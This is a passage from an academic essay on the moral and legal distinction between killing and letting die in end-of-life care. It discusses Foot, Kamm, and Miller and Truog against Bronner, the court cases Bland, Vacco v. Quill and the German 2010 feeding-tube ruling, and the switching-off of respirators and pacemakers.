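Kamm replies with a version of Rescue II in which all the victims stand to lose. Five healthy people need protection from poisonous snakes that will soon reach their town, and you can get them to hospital in time only by driving over someone blocking the road. Doing so still seems wrong, although the five would lose their lives just as he would. This is a good reason to think the distinction is more than a preference about losses.

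Kamm also thinks the right baseline is what would happen if the agent didn't intervene, except where a harm has more than one sufficient cause. Foot can't use that answer for Ben, who would have gone on living if his doctor hadn't intervened. In *Doing, Allowing, Framing*, Colombo (2024) defends the distinction more modestly, as a rule of thumb for spotting when people are especially responsible for a harm. It is reliable in ordinary cases but less so in unusual or underdescribed ones. On this view, drowning a child and letting a respirator run out of battery may not be equally easy to classify, even if each has one correct classification.

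### Which distinction matters

Foot could reply that these experiments don't address her question. She wanted to know which difference in how we are involved in a death matters morally, not when people use the word "kill", which she had dropped from her account by 1984. If people say that a doctor they dislike "ended" a patient's life, but that one they admire "allowed" the patient to die, that is one more reason not to rely on ordinary words.

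To avoid the circle, Foot needs only a description that we can apply without first knowing who did wrong. The homeless man's organs shut down before the doctor saw him, whatever the doctor thought of him. A lethal drug stops the heart whether or not the patient asked for it. Once we have described these sequences, we can ask whether it matters morally who started them. Our answers will be moral judgments, but that isn't circular. For the same reason, even if most people treated enabling as a third category, Foot would still have to ask whether removing an obstacle is closer to injuring people or to failing to help them.

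This is a good reply, but it doesn't entirely remove the problem, because Foot relies on our ordinary practice of saying what someone died of. Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues asked people almost exactly that, and the answers changed with the patient's wishes. In Ben's case, Foot can appeal to the physical facts, since his disease was still destroying his nerves. The facts help less in Clara's case, since her broken neck and the switch both explain her death. If consent affects which of them we treat as the cause, that may be why her injury seems to kill her when she asks the doctor to turn off the machine, while the intruder seems to kill her when he presses the same switch.

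## How doctors and courts classify withdrawal

If people's views about what caused a death change with the patient's wishes, judges can't settle a case by asking what most people would say. In English law, a doctor who deliberately ends a patient's life by a positive act commits murder, even at the patient's request. Yet courts in many countries let doctors turn off respirators and stop tube feeding. To explain why this isn't murder, judges have appealed to the disease that was already killing the patient, the limits of the doctor's duty to treat, and the patient's refusal of treatment. Foot's test of who started the fatal sequence depends only on the disease.

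### Anthony Bland

In April 1989, a crush at the Hillsborough football ground damaged the lungs of Anthony Bland, a seventeen-year-old Liverpool supporter, and cut off the oxygen to his brain. He never regained awareness. He could breathe unaided but couldn't swallow, so a pump fed him through a tube in his nose. More than three years later, his doctor and his parents wanted to stop the feeding, after which he would die within a week or two. A coroner had warned that this might be a crime, and the hospital trust asked the courts to declare it lawful. In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), all five judges in the House of Lords agreed that stopping the feeding was lawful.

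English criminal law generally punishes people for an omission only if they had a duty to act. Lord Goff, whose reasons the other judges broadly shared, classed stopping life support as an omission. He adopted the lawyer Glanville Williams's description of switching off a respirator as "in substance not an act but an omission to struggle". He admitted that this description is odd when the doctor takes some positive step. But he thought stopping life support was no different from never starting it, because either way the doctor refrains from doing something that might keep the patient from dying of a pre-existing condition.

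Foot would agree about the pre-existing condition, but she wouldn't need to call the doctor's act an omission. Her 1984 paper describes a respirator that needs turning on each morning, and she thought such machines showed that the line between acts and omissions was the wrong one to draw. Lord Browne-Wilkinson's speech uses a similar example, taken from a law book published the same year, of a respirator with a time-clock that someone has to reset every twelve hours. But he kept the line between acts and omissions, and classified switching off a respirator as an omission.

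Lord Goff also considered an interloper who maliciously switches off the machine. He said that the interloper may do exactly what the doctor does, but interferes with treatment that the doctor is giving, and so "is actively intervening". The patient's illness is the same in both cases, so Goff is relying on who is giving the treatment rather than on the sequence. Foot did the same in 1977, as did McMahan in the year of the ruling. This has the strange implication that whether a hand movement is an act or an omission depends on whose hand it is.

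Goff didn't rest the decision on this classification alone. He said the law ultimately distinguishes stopping treatment from giving a lethal injection because stopping may be consistent with a doctor's duty to the patient, whereas the law, "for reasons of policy", never makes a lethal injection part of that duty. Bland had never said what he would want, so his doctors could treat him without his consent only if treatment was in his best interests. The judges accepted that feeding him no longer benefited him, so the doctors had no duty to continue. Browne-Wilkinson added that they had no right to continue, since invasive treatment without a justification is battery.

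So the ruling depends on whether the doctor had a duty to treat, and the court decides what caused the death afterwards. Goff said, while discussing painkillers that shorten life, that if a doctor's treatment is lawful, the law regards the injury or disease as the only cause of death. Foot, by contrast, needs to establish what killed the patient before asking whether anyone did wrong.

Lord Mustill thought that no argument about causation could show that stopping the feeding was lawful. If it was unlawful, he said, it would obviously be a cause of Bland's death, just as a lethal injection would be: "In common sense they must all be causative or none". He agreed with the result only because the doctors no longer had a duty to feed Bland, and he called the law "morally and intellectually misshapen".

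Browne-Wilkinson found it hard to give a moral reason why doctors could let Bland die over weeks from lack of food but couldn't end his life at once. Foot could answer that Bland no longer had a claim to be fed but still had a right not to be killed, because only he could waive that right and he never had. This answer is consistent, but it isn't entirely satisfying, because a right that protects a person's say over his own life does little for someone who will never again be able to make decisions.

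### Causation and intent in *Vacco v. Quill*

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), three New York doctors challenged the state's ban on assisting suicide. New York let patients refuse life support, so a dying patient on a respirator could bring on death by having it removed, but a dying patient who wasn't on one couldn't get lethal drugs. The doctors argued that this violated the Constitution by treating similar people differently. A federal appeals court agreed, saying that withdrawing life support was "nothing more nor less than assisted suicide". The Supreme Court reversed the ruling.

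The first of Chief Justice Rehnquist's two grounds for the distinction was causation. A patient who refuses life-sustaining treatment dies from the underlying disease, but a patient who swallows a lethal drug dies from the drug. This is Foot's idea of a sequence, in almost her own terms. The Court cited other courts and the American Medical Association, which had said that a patient who refuses treatment "dies primarily because of an underlying disease". The Court didn't explain how to tell a cause from a condition, so its reasoning doesn't help with Clara, whose injury is twenty years old.

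The Court also relied on intent. A doctor who withdraws treatment may intend only to respect the patient's wishes and stop doing useless or degrading things to him, whereas a doctor who assists a suicide must intend the patient's death. Rehnquist borrowed a comparison with General Eisenhower, who knew he was sending soldiers to die in Normandy but whose purpose was to free Europe.

Intent is a poor basis for the classification. Foot pointed out that people can deliberately allow a death, and Browne-Wilkinson said that the whole purpose of stopping Bland's feeding was to bring about his death. The bioethicist Baruch Brody, whose view *Intending to avoid the treatment burdens only* discusses, thought that such intentions were common. In his clinical experience, families often find the patient's condition burdensome, not the treatment, and say that "Mama wouldn't have wanted to live this way".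 The patient's death is then the aim, or the means of ending that kind of life. The Supreme Court acknowledged in a footnote that the intentions behind withdrawing treatment and assisting suicide needn't differ in every case. This didn't undermine its ruling, because it was asking only whether New York had a rational reason for its law and didn't have to show that the two acts really differ in the way Foot claims.

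The Court based the patient's right to refuse on bodily integrity and freedom from unwanted touching, and denied any general right to hasten death. The right to refuse supports Ben's claim more strongly than either of the Court's two grounds for its classification. If nobody may keep a tube in his throat against his will, his doctor must take it out, whether or not we call that killing. Lord Goff said much the same about competent patients in England. The classification is then needed only to explain why Ben can insist on the withdrawal but not on an injection.

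### The feeding tube in Germany

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2010), came closest to Foot's view. A woman whom the court called Frau K. had been in a vegetative state since a brain haemorrhage in 2002. Shortly before the haemorrhage, she had told her daughter that she wouldn't want artificial feeding or ventilation if she became unconscious. Her children became her legal guardians, and her doctor ordered the feeding to stop, but the nursing home staff refused. As a compromise, they agreed that the children would stop the feeding themselves. The next day, the company that ran the home ordered its staff to start again. The family's lawyer, Putz, advised the daughter to cut the tube, and she did within minutes. A prosecutor had Frau K. taken to hospital, where doctors put in a new tube, and she died of her illnesses two weeks later.

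A regional court convicted Putz of attempted manslaughter. It reasoned that stopping the feeding would have been a permissible omission but cutting the tube was an act. Until then, German courts and most legal writers had held that doctors could let a patient die only by omission. Lawyers had made switching off a respirator fit this rule by describing it as an omission "normatively understood".

The BGH acquitted Putz and gave up the rule. It agreed with critics who called the relabelling an illegitimate trick, because switching off a respirator is plainly an act. It also observed that ending a treatment usually involves many steps, some active and some not, and that whether a lawyer classifies them as acts or omissions can depend on chance. The court reasoned that if patients can demand that doctors not start a treatment, they must also be able to demand that doctors stop it, by whatever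 means stopping requires.

The court replaced the old rule with a single category, the ending of treatment. A patient's consent justifies ending treatment if the patient has a life-threatening illness and the person ending it only restores a state in which a disease process already under way can take its course. Consent doesn't justify an intervention that causes death independently of the disease, such as a lethal injection, even if the patient asks for one. The court thus used Foot's sequence to limit what a patient can authorise.

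The sequence doesn't justify anything by itself, though. Without the patient's actual or presumed wish, letting the disease run its course would be unlawful. The judges still described cutting the tube as an act of killing that needed a justification. Foot took a similar position in 1977.

The patient's wish also explains why the daughter wasn't an interloper when she stopped the nursing home from feeding her mother, Frau K. On McMahan's rule, the daughter would have to count as acting for the doctor or for her mother. The court reasoned more simply that feeding Frau K. against her will would have been an unlawful attack on her body. It extended the permission to helpers whom the doctor or guardians bring in, including lawyers.

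German law also had to decide how to treat patients whose condition is stable. In 2003, a civil division of the BGH required that the illness be on an irreversibly fatal course, which is roughly the view that something must be getting worse now. That requirement would separate Clara from Ben. A 2009 law made the patient's wishes binding whatever the type or stage of the illness, and the BGH applied the same principle in 2010. The law therefore treats Clara like Ben on the basis of her wishes, and leaves open whether a broken neck can still be killing someone twenty years later.

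| | What killed the patient | The duty to treat | The patient's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* | Part of the description, but not the deciding reason | Decides the case | Unknown |
| *Vacco v. Quill* | One of two grounds for the distinction | Plays little part | Give a right to refuse treatment |
| The German ruling of 2010 | Limits what consent can justify | Ends when the patient refuses | Decide the case |

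India's Supreme Court permitted a withdrawal of life support for the first time in March 2026, according to Mohanty's *After Harish Rana's 'right to die', SC now hears a case* (2026). The patient, Harish Rana, was 32 and had been in a coma for more than twelve years, so like Bland he couldn't refuse treatment himself. In July, the state of Andhra Pradesh issued guidelines, in line with the court's, for what its officials call passive euthanasia (The News Minute, *Explained*, 2026). Foot would agree that such withdrawals are passive, but she wouldn't call them euthanasia if the patient will never wake and isn't suffering.

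### Do doctors already kill their patients?

In *Moral Fictions and Medical Ethics*, Miller, Truog and Brock (2010) argue that conventional ethics about the end of life is "radically mistaken". Doctors and judges conventionally hold that a doctor who justifiably withdraws life support doesn't cause the patient's death, intend it or bear moral responsibility for it. Miller, Truog and Brock call these beliefs moral fictions, meaning false beliefs that people hold because they want accepted practice to fit the rule that doctors must never kill. Brock had already used the story of the greedy son to argue that a doctor who removes a breathing tube kills the patient, though justifiably. If he is right, doctors break the rule every day, so breaking it can't be what makes lethal injections wrong.

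Franklin Miller and Robert Truog gave their arguments at greater length in their 2012 book, *Death, Dying, and Organ Transplantation*. They think a cause is an event or circumstance that makes the difference to whether something happens. Suppose two patients have the same condition and neither can breathe unaided. Doctors take one off a respirator, and she dies. The other stays on and lives. Since both have the condition, Miller and Truog say the withdrawal, rather than the condition, must explain why only one of them died.

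They also describe a leaking sailboat. The sailor starts a battery-powered pump, which keeps the water out until the battery runs down, and then the boat fills. We would naturally call the pump's failure a cause of the flooding. They argue that stopping a respirator is likewise a cause of the death that follows. They don't say the same about never connecting one, because they think omissions generally aren't causes.

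Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, replies that they use "cause" in a broad sense, in which turning off a respirator obviously causes the death. He argues that the rule against killing patients uses a narrow sense, in which people cause only what they do. His evidence is that doctors make the difference between life and death in many ways that nobody regards as breaking the rule.

One of his examples is a do-not-resuscitate order, which tells staff not to restart a patient's heart if it stops. Writing the order is an act, and if staff could have saved the patient, that act made the difference between life and death. Yet even Miller and Truog don't accuse a doctor who appropriately writes one of killing. In another example, a doctor stops a gunshot victim's bleeding by putting her fingers in the wounds. The victim, who is competent, demands that she stop touching him, so she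 takes her fingers out and he dies. Her act also determined whether he lived, but the bullets killed him.

Miller and Truog could say that the do-not-resuscitate order is a special case because it works through other people's omissions. Bronner answers that switching off a respirator also results in the omission of further ventilation. This answer is a little hasty, since no one omits anything when a machine stops. The doctor with her fingers in the wounds is a better example because nobody else is involved.

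Bronner also responds to the examples of the two patients and the boat. The respirator keeps the surviving patient's disease from killing her, and removing it lets the same disease kill the other patient. In the boat example, if the pump had broken down before it removed any water, we would be just as ready to call its failure a cause. So if the boat were a good comparison, never starting a respirator would also cause death, which Miller and Truog deny. Bronner prefers to compare the doctor to someone who turns off a stove under a pan of water. That person allows the water to cool, whereas making it cool would require doing something like adding ice.

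Miller and Truog cite Foot to support their claim that a doctor who withdraws life support "initiates the fatal sequence". Bronner points out that Foot said the opposite. Foot can still accept that the doctor makes the difference to whether the patient dies, and even that people may call this killing. She disagrees with Miller and Truog about whether making the difference is what matters morally.

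*Abortion Ban Advocates and Rape Exception* attributes another reply to Andrew McGee. Doctors normally stop putting food through a feeding tube before they remove it, so the patient dies because of the failure to feed, whether or not the tube is removed. Miller and Truog say that omissions aren't causes, so on their view nobody causes the death. The same can happen with a respirator. When staff change a machine or a breathing tube, they keep the patient alive by squeezing a bag, and if they stopped squeezing, they would only be omitting to continue. Browne-Wilkinson had made a similar point about Bland's tube, which "does nothing" without the food. The argument shows that anyone who draws the line between acts and omissions will give different verdicts on hospitals that stop treatment by different routes, though it doesn't show that switching off a respirator is allowing.

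Bronner's reply is best seen as a defence. If "causing" a death just means doing it rather than allowing it, we still need to know whether the doctor did it or allowed it. Bronner mostly relies on the idea that withdrawing aid is ceasing to prevent a death, which he admits is debatable. A lifeguard who brings a swimmer ashore and then throws her back into the water has done more than stop helping. To say that a respirator is more like a hand under the swimmer's head than like the shore, we need something like Foot's claim that the disease is still there and the machine is only holding it back. A doctor who switches off a respirator that others have been running also seems to prevent them from helping, as an interloper would. McMahan's answer, that they all act for the same patient's care, may be enough, but it shifts the argument from causes to who has the authority to decide.

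### Switching off a pacemaker

A pacemaker is a battery-powered device that doctors implant under the skin, usually below the collarbone, with wires running to the heart. When the heart beats too slowly, the device stimulates it with a small electrical pulse. Doctors can adjust a pacemaker without surgery, and in many cases can effectively turn it off. Some patients would then feel tired or faint. Others, whose hearts no longer produce a reliable beat of their own, could die within minutes.

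When a patient of the second kind asks a doctor to turn off his pacemaker, the doctor who does so clearly allows him to die under Foot's procedure. The illness that stops his heart from beating properly started the fatal sequence, and the doctor removes an obstacle, the pacemaker, that was holding it back. The rough check used for Ben gives the same result, since turning off a pacemaker does little to someone whose heart keeps a normal rhythm.

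Many people would still hesitate to turn off a pacemaker. A respirator stands beside the bed and needs staff and electricity, but a pacemaker works for years without anyone's attention, goes wherever the patient goes, and may seem as much a part of him as a heart valve. If it is part of him, turning it off may look more like stopping his heart than ending a treatment.

McMahan's rule supports the hesitation. A pacemaker is already working and needs nothing from the doctor who fitted it, at least until the battery runs low, so it is more like the seal on the cracked pipe than the finger in the dike. Under his rule, the doctor would kill the patient by turning it off. This holds even if the doctor acts for the patient, who owns the device, because a patient who switched it off himself would also be removing a self-sustaining barrier. Foot avoids this result because she doesn't ask whether the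 barrier sustains itself.

But Foot can't ignore the question of what belongs to the body. Suppose a patient with heart disease has a successful transplant, and someone then stops the new heart with a drug. Nobody would say that the new heart had been holding back the heart disease, which then killed him. Foot could say that a transplant ends the old sequence, because the diseased heart is gone and the patient's body does the work again. A pacemaker leaves the faulty heart in place and makes up for the fault beat by beat. The difference is real, but an implant that permanently repaired the heart's own signals would fall somewhere in between.

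Bronner has argued that turning off a total artificial heart, a machine that replaces the patient's own, is killing even if ending other kinds of life support isn't. Foot's account offers an explanation that Bronner's 2018 paper doesn't give. Surgeons remove most of the patient's heart to make room for the machine, and no one can survive that without a replacement. So the surgeons partly created the condition that would kill the patient without the machine, and the doctor who turns it off is somewhat like the anaesthetist who paralyses a patient and then stops the respirator.

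The same reasoning causes trouble with pacemakers. When drugs can't control a patient's fast, irregular heartbeat, doctors may fit a pacemaker and then deliberately destroy the tissue that carries signals to the heart's lower chambers. Some of these patients could die if the pacemaker stopped, and the cause would be damage that doctors had done. On Foot's test, turning off such a pacemaker would be doing harm, while turning off an identical one in a patient whose signals had failed through illness would be allowing it.

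If both patients asked for it, Foot could say that neither withdrawal violates a right, since she thought patients could consent to being killed. A doctor who believes that he must never kill can't give that answer. He would have to find out how each patient's heart had been damaged before turning off either device, and it is hard to believe that this should decide whether he may do so. The German court's requirement that a disease process already be under way raises the same difficulty. Perhaps we should count the damage as part of a treatment that the patient accepted and may now end as a whole. That is sensible, but it is Foot's treatment explanation, which doesn't follow from the sequence alone.

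### Is stopping really the same as not starting?

Professional guidance generally holds that withholding and withdrawing treatment are ethically equivalent. The American Medical Association's ethics council said in 1992 that neither was inherently contrary to a doctor's duties to benefit patients and not to harm them. In *Bland*, Lord Lowry gave a practical reason for the same rule. If only stopping were unlawful, a doctor who tried a treatment and stopped when it failed would be at legal risk, while one who never treated the patient would be safe.

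Foot agrees with the rule as far as classification goes, since Anna's doctor and Ben's doctor both allow a death. But on her account, the rule can't apply where doctors created the need for the machine, as the anaesthetist did. And even when stopping treatment and not starting it both count as allowing a death, they may not be equally permissible, because a patient already on a respirator may have a stronger claim to it than one who isn't.

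It is less clear that clinicians believe the rule. Borsellino (2015), in *Limitation of the therapeutic effort*, writes that conventional wisdom still treats withdrawing as ethically and legally different from not starting, though she doesn't measure how common that opinion is. The nursing-home staff in the German case were willing to care for Frau K. while her children stopped the feeding, but wouldn't stop it themselves even when her doctor ordered it. Lord Mustill expected that stopping Bland's treatment would go against the nurses' instincts and training. These are only two cases, and both involve feeding, which may be harder for staff to stop than a machine.

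Spranzi's report about intensive-care doctors may not conflict with the experiment by Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues, in which medical students and professionals paid no attention to the contrast between acting and omitting. People can describe two decisions in the same way and still find one much harder to carry out.

*On the ethics of withholding and withdrawing medical treatment* considers one reason why stopping might be harder. Stopping chemotherapy usually has no immediate effect on whether the patient lives, and may even make him better off. But stopping a respirator brings about the death of a patient who can't breathe on his own, often while the doctor is in the room, so the doctor can look like the decisive cause. Foot's account implies that this appearance is misleading if an illness took away the patient's ability to breathe. The doctor does the same kind of thing whether the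 patient dies ten minutes after the respirator is stopped or two days later.
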